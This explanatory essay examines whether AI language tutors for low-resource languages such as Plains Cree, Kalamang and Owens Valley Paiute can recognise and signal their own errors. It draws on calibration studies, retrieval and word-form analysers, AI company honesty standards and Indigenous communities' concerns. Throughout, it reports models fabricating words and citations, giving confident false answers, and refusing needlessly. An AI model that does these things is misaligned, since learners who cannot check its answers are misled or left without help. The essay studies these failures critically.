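Google has published less about abstention. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That score doesn't separate wrong answers from declined ones in the remaining 27.9%, a distinction that matters to a learner. When Mashable asked why Gemini's system cards lack data on hallucinations, a spokesperson called improving factuality an ongoing scientific effort. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports few unjustified refusals, but refusing a harmless request is different from declining to guess.

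OpenAI gave a fuller breakdown in a post that accompanied the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. On SimpleQA, the original version of the same test, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5 Thinking Mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The newer model gave 2 fewer right answers per hundred questions and 49 fewer wrong ones, which is much better overall. Even so, 54% of the answers it did give were wrong. Both models are small and over a year old, but the result shows that a fairly cautious model can still get most of its answers wrong when it is asked questions it mostly can't answer.

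### Tests on unfamiliar subjects

A few studies have trained a model on one kind of question and tested it on another. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. In *R-Tuning* (2024), Zhang, Diao and colleagues taught models to express uncertainty about training questions they had got wrong, and the skill extended to other datasets.

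Damani and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a model with a reward for honest confidence. On new datasets, the model's ranking of its answers held up much better than its calibration did.

If vocabulary behaves the same way, a developer could keep the model's ranking of its answers by confidence and use a short list of known words to check how often its "80%" answers are right in Cree. But the new datasets in these studies covered general knowledge, maths and other well-documented subjects. In the African languages Grimbly studied, the ranking itself was poor, and adjusting the percentages cannot fix that.

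### Asking in other languages

One proposed substitute for an answer key is what a model knows in other languages. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, found that existing abstention methods did up to 20.5% worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In their method, the model proposes an answer, comments on it in several related languages, and uses these comments to decide whether to abstain. In tests with three models and three sets of questions, this improved results in low-resource languages by up to 9.2% over strong alternatives.

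The method runs without an answer key, although the researchers needed one to measure how well it worked. They also asked questions in each language, such as commonsense questions in Bengali, which a speaker of a related language could judge as well as anyone. Vocabulary questions are harder, though a related language can help when the words are similar. For example, the Ojibwe word for "beaver" is *amik*, which makes *amisk* more plausible in Cree. But Ojibwe is also a sparse-data subject, so the model's comments in it may be no better than its Cree.

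Related languages with more text can mislead a model. The models that tried to write Tulu kept using words from Kannada. If a developer asked such a model to comment in Kannada on a Kannada word in a Tulu lesson, it might well approve the word because it is correct in Kannada.

In *MKA* (2025), Duwal tested another method, which puts the same question to a model in several languages and has the model abstain when its answers don't agree well enough. The benefit varied by model and language. Accuracy improved by 71% over a baseline for Bengali and by 15.5% for English.

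Agreement between a model's answers in different languages is good evidence that they are right when its mistakes would differ by language. LLaMA 70B's answer about the capital of Irion County, for example, changed with the language. Agreement is weak evidence when the mistakes have a common cause. If a learner asks for the Cree word for "borrow" in English, French and German, the model uses the same knowledge of Cree each time, so it may rely on the same faulty web page or build the same false word by the same rule.

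The same problem arises when two models agree. Suppose a model knows 40 words out of 100 and gives the right answer for each of them in every language. If it also gives the same wrong answer in every language for 10% of the other 60, then 87% of the answers that match across languages are right. If it does so for 90% of the other 60, only 43% of the matching answers are right, hardly better than the 40% in the whole list. Without an answer key, the developer can't find out how many errors are shared.

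Requiring a model's answers to agree across languages can also lead to rejecting correct ones. On the ECLeKTic questions, a model that learned a fact from a Hebrew article may get it right in Hebrew and wrong in the other 11 languages. Most of what a model has read about Cree vocabulary is probably in English or French, so if the comparison included Japanese and Hindi, wrong answers in those languages could outnumber the correct ones.

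A developer who uses agreement as a training reward risks teaching the model to give false answers consistently. Suppose a model translates "she saw" 10 times, giving the invented word *tamenik* in 3 attempts and a different word in each of the other 7. If training rewards the most common answer, the model will learn to give *tamenik* nearly every time, whether or not the word exists. Once this has happened across the whole vocabulary, agreement no longer helps separate real words from false ones. Using agreement to filter a model's answers is much safer than using it to train the model.

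### Words that certainly do not exist

A developer who makes up a word knows that any definition of it is false, so she needs no answer key. Models treat invented terms much like very rare real ones. Jung and Gonen used invented terms only as a test, but the developer could also use them for training, by rewarding the model when it replies that it doesn't recognise them.

Anthropic tests Claude in a similar way. For Mythos Preview, it made up concepts, theories and research, then asked about each one directly ("Does X exist?") and with a question that assumed it was real ("How is X typically applied?"). Anthropic counted a model as dishonest if it rejected the concept when asked directly but treated it as real in answering the other question. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the models tested. But a model that wrongly treats the concept as real both times is also consistent, so this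 measure misses some fabrications.

Anthropic also gave models 500 tasks that required a tool it hadn't connected, such as a database, and another 500 that lacked some essential context. Again, the testers knew the right behaviour because they controlled which tools and context were available. Mythos Preview fabricated least often in both sets.

This approach is difficult to apply to small languages because it is hard to be sure that a word doesn't exist. A Cree word can be missing from every document the developer searches and still be in daily use. Cree verbs also take many forms, so an invented string could easily be one of them. If the developer avoids this by choosing strings that break the spelling rules, she teaches the model to catch errors like *aknowimid*, which a beginner might notice anyway.

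Invented words also work only for translation into English, whereas learners usually ask for the Cree equivalent of a real English word. The developer could ask for "borrow" in a made-up language, but the model might then learn to decline because the language's name is unfamiliar. That caution might not carry over to Plains Cree, whose name is familiar.

Finally, "I don't know" is the right reply to every invented word, so a model trained only on invented words could score perfectly by refusing all vocabulary questions. To prevent this, the developer has to mix in real words that the model knows, and she needs at least a small answer key for those.

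### Holding back part of a dictionary

Many small languages have at least a short word list, dictionary or grammar. A developer can use some entries to train the model's confidence and keep the rest to test it. This is the most direct substitute because the test questions closely resemble the learner's own.

Ordinary training on the dictionary entries could stop the model from abstaining, as Wei and colleagues found. The developer would do better to let the model answer first and use the dictionary only to grade its answers and confidence.

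Grading needs care too, because a correct answer may not match the reference. Arppe spells the Cree word for having a meal *mîcisow*, while ChatGPT wrote *mīcisow*, with a different mark over the first i. A program that compares the letters would mark this as an error and reward the model for expressing low confidence in a correct word. A dictionary may also list only one word where speakers use three.

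Short word lists limit how much a test can prove. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of the model's confident answers are wrong. She has to check 59 confident answers and find no errors. She would need nearly 800 held-back entries to get that many at the 7.6% coverage that Grimbly found in African languages, and more if even one of the 59 was wrong. Many word lists aren't that long, especially after she has set aside some entries for training.

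Even a good result may overstate how well the model does. If the dictionary is online, it may have been in the model's pretraining data. If so, the model will do better on words in the dictionary than on words missing from it, which are the ones the learner is most likely to need help with.

For a language with no list, a developer could hold back whole languages instead. She could train a model's caution on the vocabulary of, say, 30 languages with dictionaries, then test it on 10 others left out of training. The linguistic atlas that Arčon and colleagues used covers 2,660 languages, which would allow a much larger experiment on grammar. The questions would need an "I don't know" option, which the original test lacked, and she should hold back whole language families so that the model can't rely on close relatives. If a model trained this way still declined to guess about the held-back languages,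 that would be the best evidence yet that caution carries over. It wouldn't settle the question for the least documented languages, because linguists have described at least some of the grammar of every language in the atlas.

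## Can outside sources stand in for the model's own confidence?

A developer who has a dictionary can let the model consult it through retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the dictionary for entries that match the learner's question, adds them to the text the model receives, and tells the model to answer from them and name the entry it used. This also works with grammars and text collections. If the source is short enough, the software can skip the search and supply all of it.

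When a model names a source, the learner can check whether the source supports the claim, even if she can't check the claim herself. A learner who knows no Cree would need a Cree speaker to confirm that *amisk* really means "beaver", but she can open the dictionary entry the model named and see whether it gives that translation.

A source can also help her decide which answers to keep. Suppose she asks for 100 words and the dictionary has 70 of them. The model copies 68 correctly and picks the wrong entry for 2. It answers the other 30 from memory and gets 12 right. If she can see which words came from the dictionary, she can separate a group that is 97% right from one that is 40% right. Treating the dictionary words as the confident ones gives an AUROC of 0.875, better than Model C's 0.83, even if the model has no internal sign of its own errors.

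That example assumes the model nearly always finds the right entry and reads it correctly. Experiments with grammar books suggest that this assumption is often too optimistic.

### Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua that barely appears in models' training data, but a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues tested whether models could translate Kalamang when given this grammar. The results suggested that they could, at least at a basic level.

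Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, then tested which parts of the book had helped. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its explanations separately. They scored the model's translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of a reference translation's characters and words the output matches.

| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
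|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Explanations make up over 80% of the grammar book, but adding them to the examples made no real difference when translating into English. Adding them raised the score by 3.6 points when translating into Kalamang, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to the extra vocabulary. Across all their tests, scores rose with the share of test words that appeared in the supplied text. The test had only 100 sentences and the model dates from 2024, but results were similar for Nepali and Guarani.

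This suggests that a tutor should show the learner a sentence from the book whenever it can. The model seems better at reusing a sentence than applying a rule, and the learner can check a sentence against the book much more easily.

Grammar explanations help a model more when someone has already found the right one. In *LingGym*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 19,612 example sentences from grammar books for 18 low-resource languages, hid a word in each, and asked models to choose it from four options. The best model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, got 40% right from the sentence alone and 48% when it also saw grammatical labels for the other words. Adding the book's paragraph about the construction raised this to 66%, and adding an English translation raised it to 81%. The translation sometimes hints at the missing word, so the last figure is a bit inflated. An AI tutor would also have to find the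 right paragraph, which these models were always given.

Even with this help, DeepSeek gave *maweka* as the word for "also" in Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea. The correct form is *moweka*. A learner would have to compare the answer with the book letter by letter to notice the error.

Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, found that models also have trouble applying the right rules. They gave models the relevant dictionary entries and grammar rules for each sentence, then tested whether adding a step-by-step analysis, built from expert annotations, improved the English translations, which another model graded from 0 to 100. The analysis raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 43 to 65 for Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers, but only from 60 to 63 for Xibe, a language of northwest China.

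The researchers then trained smaller models to write the analysis themselves. The models soon copied the format but often misread the structure of the sentence or chose the wrong sense of a word. On Chintang, Qwen3-8B scored 24 without an analysis, 46 with one written by experts, and 26 after learning to write its own. A tutor may therefore quote the correct rule and still give the learner a sentence that breaks it.

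### Tutors trained on dictionaries

*AFRILANGTUTOR* uses dictionaries for training. Its researchers collected 194,792 entries in ten African languages, had native speakers check them, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn them into sample lessons, and trained two small models on the lessons. The tutors don't look anything up when they answer, so they have no dictionary entry to show the learner.

GPT-5.2 graded the tutors' answers out of 100. Training raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 58.5 to 69.9 and Gemma-3-12B's from 59.9 to 65.9. Both trained models did best on questions that assumed a false meaning for a word, which is encouraging because a learner may well repeat an error from an earlier lesson. Before training, Llama scored 69 for coherence and naturalness but only 43 for linguistic and cultural accuracy, so its answers sounded more accurate than they were.

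Native speakers also graded 100 samples per language and mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2. The gap was especially large for accuracy and teaching quality, and smaller for coherence and naturalness. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 underrates the answers, though the speakers may also have been generous. Either way, the model and the speakers agreed best on a quality that someone who doesn't know the language could partly judge. A developer shouldn't substitute a model's grades for speakers' grades on accuracy.

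### Agents that cite their sources

*LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (Yang, Hammerly and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that shows its sources. An agent is a model that runs its own searches and decides what to do next. This one reads a grammar of a language to answer questions such as whether the language has a definite article. For each claim, it records the passage it relied on and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a second pass then tries to disprove the conclusion.

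The researchers compared the agent's answers for 25 languages with those of human experts in Grambank, a database of grammatical features. Agents that read the grammar's explanations generally did better than agents that saw only its labelled example sentences. On a 100-point measure of agreement, the advantage was 9.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 4.6 for Gemma 4 31B, but there was no significant difference for Qwen3.6 27B. Adding the examples to the explanations did not significantly improve any model's score.

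In the Kalamang test, by contrast, the examples helped more than the explanations, probably because the tasks differ. An explanation can directly answer a question about how a language works, while someone translating a sentence mostly needs vocabulary and examples to copy. A language tutor needs both explanations and examples.

Yang and colleagues also examined 180 answers that disagreed with the experts. In some, the agent found the right passage but misread it. For example, it counted three Papuan Malay words as auxiliary verbs, although the grammar's author classes them as adverbs. In others, it looked in the wrong place. When asked whether Japhug, a language of China, can form object nouns from verbs, it searched the sections on forming nouns, but the Japhug grammar covers the construction under "object participles".

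The agent gave its wrong answer about Japhug a confidence of only 0.10 and flagged it for human review, which is what a learner would want. It did much worse when it tested the generalisation that verbs marking person always mark tense or mood as well. It declared the generalisation false with a confidence of 0.95 because of one supposed counterexample, the East African language Ik. But Ik expresses past tense through a combination of markers, and the agent had wrongly looked only for a dedicated marker. It had also planned to read about Ik's sounds instead of its verbs.

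The two cases show that an answer can be wrong even when it comes with citations and a high confidence score. They are too few to show how well calibrated the agent is, which the study doesn't measure.

Models also differed on when a grammar book had too little evidence to answer a question. Yang and colleagues tested ten generalisations on ten languages, giving each model the same grammars. GPT-5.4 mini rated the evidence insufficient for 8 of the 10 languages on average, and Gemma 4 31B for only about 1. One AI tutor might therefore tell a learner that the grammar doesn't settle her question, while another using the same grammar gives her an answer.

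### Checking the form of a word

A word-form analyser can catch some errors without a language model. It is a program with a list of word stems and rules for combining them with prefixes and endings. Linguists write the rules by hand, so the program needs no large body of text. It accepts a word if it can build the whole word from listed pieces in a permitted order.

Arppe's laboratory has developed an analyser for Plains Cree, in which a single verb has far more forms than a printed dictionary could list. Here is how such a program would treat three forms of the verb for having a meal:

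| Form | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *mîcisow* | *mîciso* + *-w* | Accepted: "someone is having a meal" |
| *nimîcison* | *ni-* + *mîciso* + *-n* | Accepted: "I am having a meal" |
| *nimîcisow* | *ni-* + *mîciso* + *-w* | Rejected: *ni-* can't occur with *-w* here |

The last form is invented, but a model could easily produce it by adding the prefix for "I" to the dictionary form. A beginner might accept it because she would recognise both parts. A dictionary connected to an analyser can also take her from *nimîcison* to the entry for *mîcisow*, which she might not find on her own.

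An analyser can also accept a word that doesn't exist. If it let any two nouns combine, it would accept *gaothmhoill*, a made-up Irish word for "windmill", because both parts are real nouns. The developer could restrict the analyser to a list of known compounds, but it would then reject every real compound missing from the list.

In the Irish study, checking words against the rules alone would have caught 60% of the words that GPT-4o mini invented, but only 29% of those that the stronger GPT-4o invented. A good list of stems would catch more, because a word can follow the rules and still contain an invented stem.

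An analyser also doesn't check whether the model has given a word the right meaning. It accepts *amisk* whether the model translates it as "beaver" or "time".

### How a citation can mislead

If the model names a source, the learner can catch some of its errors by looking up the passage, but not all of them:

| What went wrong | What she finds |
|---|---|
| The model invented the citation | No such book, page or entry |
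| The model misread the passage | A passage that doesn't support the answer, if she can follow it |
| The source covers another dialect | A matching entry for a word that people around her don't use |
| A machine wrote the source | A matching entry for a word that may not exist |
| No source covers the question | Nothing to check |

Invented citations are the easiest of these problems to prevent. A model working from memory can make up a reference as easily as it can make up a word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. The agent that reads grammars has to cite the identifier of a passage in its collection, and a simple program can confirm that the passage exists. Confirming automatically that the passage supports the claim is much harder.

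A learner can usually spot a misread dictionary entry just by comparing the word with its translation. A misread grammar is harder to catch. To find the Papuan Malay error, she would have to know the difference between an auxiliary and an adverb and find the author's classification. Linguists write most reference grammars for other linguists, so she may not understand a cited grammar even if she can open it.

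Dialects can make a correct citation misleading. Plains Cree speakers call a Cree person *nêhiyaw*, while Woods Cree speakers say *nîhithaw*. A learner who searches for "Cree dictionary" might find either word and could end up with a list that mixes the two dialects. Spelling conventions also differ, so she may wrongly conclude that a dictionary lacks a word it spells another way.

The agent's scores may reflect a similar problem. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the agent that read grammars agreed least with the experts about which features were present in Kalamang, Moloko and Karbi. The experts had used older descriptions of all three languages than the agent did. The agent's book on Karbi also describes a particular variety, Amri Karbi. So some of the agent's apparent errors could be correct readings of a different book.

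Machine-written sources are more dangerous because checking the citation makes the learner more confident in a false answer. If a model finds *amisk* wrongly defined as "time" in a book like the one sold on Amazon, it can quote the book accurately and link to the right page. Uncorrected machine translations on Wikipedia carry the same risk. The publication date is a useful clue, since a dictionary printed in 2001 can't contain a chatbot's inventions. A developer can also limit the search to sources that speakers or linguists have approved, which is safer than searching the whole web.

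Many languages have few reference sources to approve. *AFRILANGTUTOR* cites estimates that about 75% of languages have a dictionary and 60% have a grammar. Some dictionaries exist only on paper or as scanned pages. The project's researchers had to convert scanned dictionaries into text with software that misread some characters, and they relied on native speakers to correct the results.

### What a fluent speaker can check

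A dictionary shows that someone recorded a word, and an analyser shows that its form is possible. A fluent speaker can tell the learner whether people still use it, whether it would sound rude to an elder, and whether her pronunciation is close enough to understand. Yang and colleagues describe reference grammars as static snapshots of languages that keep changing. A word that is correct in a 1978 grammar can sound strange today.

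Speakers can also judge whole sentences. The grading guide for *AFRILANGTUTOR* marks down literal translations that are technically correct but socially awkward. Such a translation could pass every check in this section, because each word is in the dictionary and each ending follows the rules. A speaker would notice the problem and could suggest what to say instead.

One speaker can't settle every question, though. She may reject a word that is normal in the next community, or be unsure of a technical term. And in a language with a few dozen speakers, she may not have time to check a hundred words for every learner, so it makes sense to save her time for questions a dictionary can't answer.

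## How should a model word its answers to a learner who cannot check them?

A model that has no dictionary to copy from can add a warning, label each word, give percentages, leave words out, explain where a form came from, or send the learner to someone who knows. The best choice depends mostly on whether the model's confidence is higher for its right words than for its wrong ones.

### A lesson of ten words

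Suppose the learner asks for ten words to start with. The numbers here are invented:

| Words | Chance that each is right | Right, on average | False, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| water, mother, dog, two | 95% | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| river, snow, to sleep | 70% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| sister-in-law, elbow, to borrow | 20% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| All ten | | 6.5 | 3.5 |

If the model teaches all ten words as a plain list, she learns 3.5 false words on average. If it teaches only the four words it is more than 80% sure of, the average falls to 0.2. If the errors are independent, about four in five of these short lessons contain no false words, compared with about one in 450 of the full lessons.

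This model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones quite well, with an AUROC of about 0.86. Suppose instead that its confidence were unrelated to whether a word is right. It would still get 6.5 of the ten words right on average, but the four it was most confident about would be no more reliable than a random four, and on average 1.4 of them would be false. The learner can't tell the two lessons apart, because in both she sees four words taught with confidence.

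### When leaving words out helps

Whether the model should abstain also depends on how much harm a false word does. Give the lesson 1 point for each right word and subtract a penalty for each false one:

| What the model teaches | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words | 6.5 | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| The seven it is at least 70% sure of | 5.9 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| The four it is 95% sure of | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
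| Four words, if confidence is uninformative | 2.6 | 1.2 | −1.6 |

When confidence is informative, dropping the last three words is an easy decision because it removes 2.4 false words and only 0.6 right ones. Dropping the middle three is harder, since 2.1 right words are lost to avoid 0.9 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false word does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right word does good.

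When confidence is uninformative, each word has a 65% chance of being right, whichever ones the model picks, so teaching only some of them is never the best policy. The model should teach all ten words if the penalty is 1 and none if it is 3.

The learner can't memorise a word she never sees, which gives abstention an advantage over any form of wording. The main objection is that it also withholds correct words. Teaching only the top four leaves out 2.7 of the 6.5 right ones, and a learner who feels she is getting too little may turn to a less careful source, such as the books that Amazon was selling. The model can reduce the loss by naming the words it left out. If it says "I don't know the word for 'elbow'", she knows what to ask a speaker.

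### Disclaimers, labels and numbers

A model can give a general disclaimer even when it doesn't know which of its words are wrong. But "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of a tutor that gets one word in a thousand wrong and one that gets a third of them wrong. "About a third of the words I give you in this language are wrong" is far more useful, because it lets the learner decide whether to take the lesson at all. However, someone has to measure the error rate for her language, and even then she can't tell which words are wrong.

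Labelling each word lets her choose how far to rely on it. If the model marks the groups as "known", "probable" and "guess", she still gets all 6.5 right words, and she can memorise the first group, treat the second as provisional and skip the third. The labels need a key, such as "probable means about 7 in 10", because people disagree about what hedges mean. The words the model is confident about also need a label, or at least a note that unmarked words are the reliable ones.

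Confidence labels fail when the model's confidence doesn't track whether it is right. They then do more harm than a general disclaimer would, because a learner who sees "known" next to an invented word has an added reason to believe it.

A percentage lets the learner set her own cut-off. She might accept a word marked 70% for a chat with a patient speaker, but would want a much higher figure for a tattoo or a baby's name. But "70%" looks like a measurement even if the model made it up, and stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the four signals that Terranova and colleagues compared. A developer could replace the model's own figure with a measured one, such as the share of similar answers that matched a dictionary. In the ten-word lesson, three labels with a key carry exactly the same information as ten percentages and are easier to read.

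### Where a word came from

A model can also describe the evidence for a word by saying whether the form is attested, meaning that someone has recorded it in use, or whether the model derived it by applying a rule. Historical linguists mark this difference by putting an asterisk before a reconstructed word that appears in no text.

Suppose a lesson includes "she sleeps", which the model has seen, and "I sleep", which it built by adding a prefix. If the learner knows which is which and a speaker later corrects "I sleep", she can suspect every other form built with that prefix. Otherwise, she corrects only that word. Labeling built forms would also have warned learners that GPT-4o mini had put together *gaothmhoill*, its supposed Irish word for "windmill", from two real nouns.

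A model working from memory keeps no record of where it got a form, so it can also fabricate the claim that a form is attested. The distinction between attested and derived forms is much more trustworthy when separate software derives the forms or supplies the recorded words.

WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* describes a tool built roughly this way. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, developed it with two colleagues for Owens Valley Paiute. People supply the vocabulary and grammar rules, and a language model helps combine them. In one example, Coleman supplied the words for "water", "drink" and "he", showed how to say "drink water", and asked for "he will drink water". WHYY reports that, unlike ordinary chatbots, the tool does not give wrong translations when it lacks the answer.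 It is at an early stage, and a wrong grammar rule would presumably still produce wrong sentences.

It also helps to label which words the model copied from a source and which it recalled from memory. The software can add this label from its record of retrieved entries, without relying on the model to identify its sources. If a dictionary contains four of the ten words and the model copies entries correctly 97% of the time, an average of about 0.1 of those four words will be wrong, even when the model's confidence is uninformative.

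The source may be wrong, though, and for the six words that are not in the dictionary, "from memory" is just another disclaimer.

### Sending the learner to someone who knows

A fluent speaker or a good dictionary can replace a false word with the right one, which none of the options so far can do, so the model should say where to find one. This advice is most useful when it lists the doubtful words, because a speaker can check three of them in a minute. Adding "please consult a fluent speaker" to the end of every reply amounts to a general disclaimer.

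The learner asked the model because she has no speaker to ask, so referring her to a reference work is often more realistic than telling her to check with a speaker. Coleman, for example, has put a dictionary of Owens Valley Paiute online under the name Kubishi. A developer should have the model recommend only works from a checked list, so that it doesn't invent a title.

### What the learner reads first

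In a line such as "she saw: *tamenik* (though I'm not sure of this one)", the learner reads the invented word, and may say it aloud, before she reaches the warning. If she copies the list into a notebook or flashcard app, she will probably copy the word without the warning.

Putting the warning first is mostly common sense, but two findings from earlier experiments also support it, because they suggest that a false first impression is hard to undo. Doctors deferred more to an AI's diagnosis when they saw it before forming their own view, and people who had worked with a faulty AI kept repeating its errors after it was gone.

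A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so if it puts "I'm not sure" before a word, it has to judge its confidence in an answer it hasn't yet produced. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stored an assessment of its answer just after the answer ended, which suggests it would be better for the model to draft all ten words out of the learner's sight, assess each one, and then write the reply. Models that reason before answering can already do this, and for other models the software could rearrange the draft.

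For the ten-word lesson, a reply in this order might begin with the four reliable words and say that they are reliable. It would then list "river", "snow" and "to sleep" under the heading "Probably right, about 7 in 10". It would end: "I don't know 'sister-in-law', 'elbow' or 'to borrow'. I could guess, but most of my guesses would be wrong." Up to this point, she would see 1.1 false words on average, 0.9 of them under the "Probably right" heading. If she then asks for the guesses, the model can give them, since she has already read the warning.

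The usefulness of that reply depends on how well the model's confidence predicts whether it is right. If the confidence is uninformative, the headings are misleading, and an honest reply would instead give an overall error rate and cite sources for the words that have them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, lists being "calibrated" among the parts of honesty. Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence, acknowledge when it is unsure or doesn't know, and avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". The standard therefore covers both whether Claude's confidence matches the truth and whether its wording matches its confidence. When a model is confident but wrong, as with an invented word that it gives every time, it can meet only the second requirement.

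Under the constitution, Claude also must not create false impressions through selective emphasis or misleading implicature, meaning what a statement suggests without stating it. A plain list of ten words suggests that all ten are equally reliable, so a model that knew three were guesses would seem to break this rule without writing anything it believed to be false. The constitution also says Claude should be open about any part of a task it isn't doing, so it may decline to teach three of the words, but it shouldn't present the other seven as the whole lesson.

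Askell and Carlsmith are just as critical of too much caution. They don't want help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", and they count unnecessary disclaimers and wishy-washy replies as failures. They hold that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. They generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, so Claude has to work out for itself how to word its answer about a verb it is unsure about.

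OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For a language learner, this favours labels over silently deciding what to leave out.

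An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a stricter-sounding rule. Under that rule, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding was a form of lying, and the model was expected to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for ten Cree adjectives contains such a premise.

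KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the October revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, which now depends more on what users prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy. The three words with a 70% chance of being right are a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

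OpenAI and Anthropic seem to differ on how far an app maker can change these defaults. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec made its rule against misleading users a default that explicit instructions, including an app developer's, could override. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude a new name and personality, but doesn't let them make it give false information that could deceive users. This matters because a learner may use a model through a language app whose maker wants the tutor to sound confident.

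Neither company claims that its models always meet its standard. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in its own tests of compliance with the Spec. Those tests cover every part of the Spec that applies to text, so they don't show how well the models express uncertainty.

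### Language communities and control

For some language communities, how a tutor words its replies is a secondary concern. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation in British Columbia, and the nonprofit Endangered Languages Project wrote *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (June 2026) with Aidan Pine. It warns that AI tools confidently deliver fabricated information, which does disproportionate harm to languages with few fluent speakers. Its examples include fake vocabulary books, as well as garbled disaster-relief information that US federal emergency services sent out in Alaska Native languages, apparently after machine translation.

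The harm would be greater for small languages. A learner who uses a false Spanish word can soon be corrected, because millions of people speak Spanish. In a language with 30 fluent speakers and 300 learners, an error that many learners pick up from the same model could become more common than the correct word.

The two organisations and Pine also argue that AI companies exaggerate the benefits. To their knowledge, almost no AI technology can reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language, and a demonstration in English can hide this. The exaggeration then draws money and attention away from the community-led work that keeps a language in use. An honest disclaimer inside the product does not address this objection, because funders decide before anyone reads the disclaimer.

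Good calibration also doesn't answer the objection that Pine and the two organisations raise about consent. They say Meta built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada from scraped recordings, apparently against the data provider's terms, and released them without the speakers' knowledge or permission. A tutor trained that way would be objectionable even if every word it taught were correct. Pine and the organisations want communities to own the data and models entirely, and companies to seek consent throughout a project, including before release. They also suggest asking companies whether qualified speakers review a model before release, and how the company checks that those speakers have the authority to share or verify what belongs to their community.

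These demands directly affect calibration because a developer needs an answer key to measure how often a tutor is right, and the best one may be a word list that the community has chosen to keep private. Publishing an accurate error rate would not justify scraping that list, so the developer has to ask the community for permission, which it may refuse.

Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, argues that Indigenous people should also decide what counts as good enough. WHYY reports that he typed a Māori sentence meaning "Men and women hold on to the land" into a popular translation tool, which returned "white man, white woman, keep the land". A general accuracy score might count this as one poor translation among many, although a Māori speaker would probably consider it much worse, given the history of land in New Zealand.

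Jones isn't opposed to the technology. Te Hiku Media taught its own people to label recordings, and built a speech recogniser with 92% accuracy and an app that helps people improve their pronunciation. Unpublished's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026), a repost of a CBC News story, reports that some First Nations in Canada are also turning to AI that the community curates and controls. Canadian Geographic's *AI can help protect threatened languages — but it can also exploit them* (2026) describes Indigenous developers who are building teaching tools while guarding their languages against extraction and misuse.

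### Learners who have no teacher

The argument for access is that if the model refuses, a learner with no class, speaker or dictionary gets no words at all, or buys a book that is worse than the model. By comparison, getting 6.5 words out of ten right looks like a good start. The chair of a United Nations panel on Indigenous peoples and AI named language revitalisation among the technology's opportunities, but also raised concerns about misrepresentation. Feakins (2026), in *AI is helping bring Indigenous languages back from the brink*, reports similar hopes in Canada, as well as open questions about who owns and controls the data.

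Coleman's own experience supports part of this argument. He grew up knowing a few words of Paiute, such as "water" and "sit", and learned the language from an archive that held an old dictionary and recordings of his elders, including his great-great-great-grandfather. Having material he could study alone evidently helped him a great deal. But his ancestors really spoke the words on those recordings, so his experience shows the value of a reliable record and is little evidence for the value of a model's guesses.

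Access is most valuable to a learner who will later meet speakers and can then unlearn her mistakes. It is less valuable to one who never will, and it is riskiest when a learner plans to teach others or publish what she has learned. A tutor could ask about each learner's plans before the first lesson and use them to set how confident it must be to teach a word. That would be more respectful than deciding for everyone that no words are better than doubtful ones, although it wouldn't settle whether the company had permission to teach the language.

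### Does honest doubt make a tutor useless?

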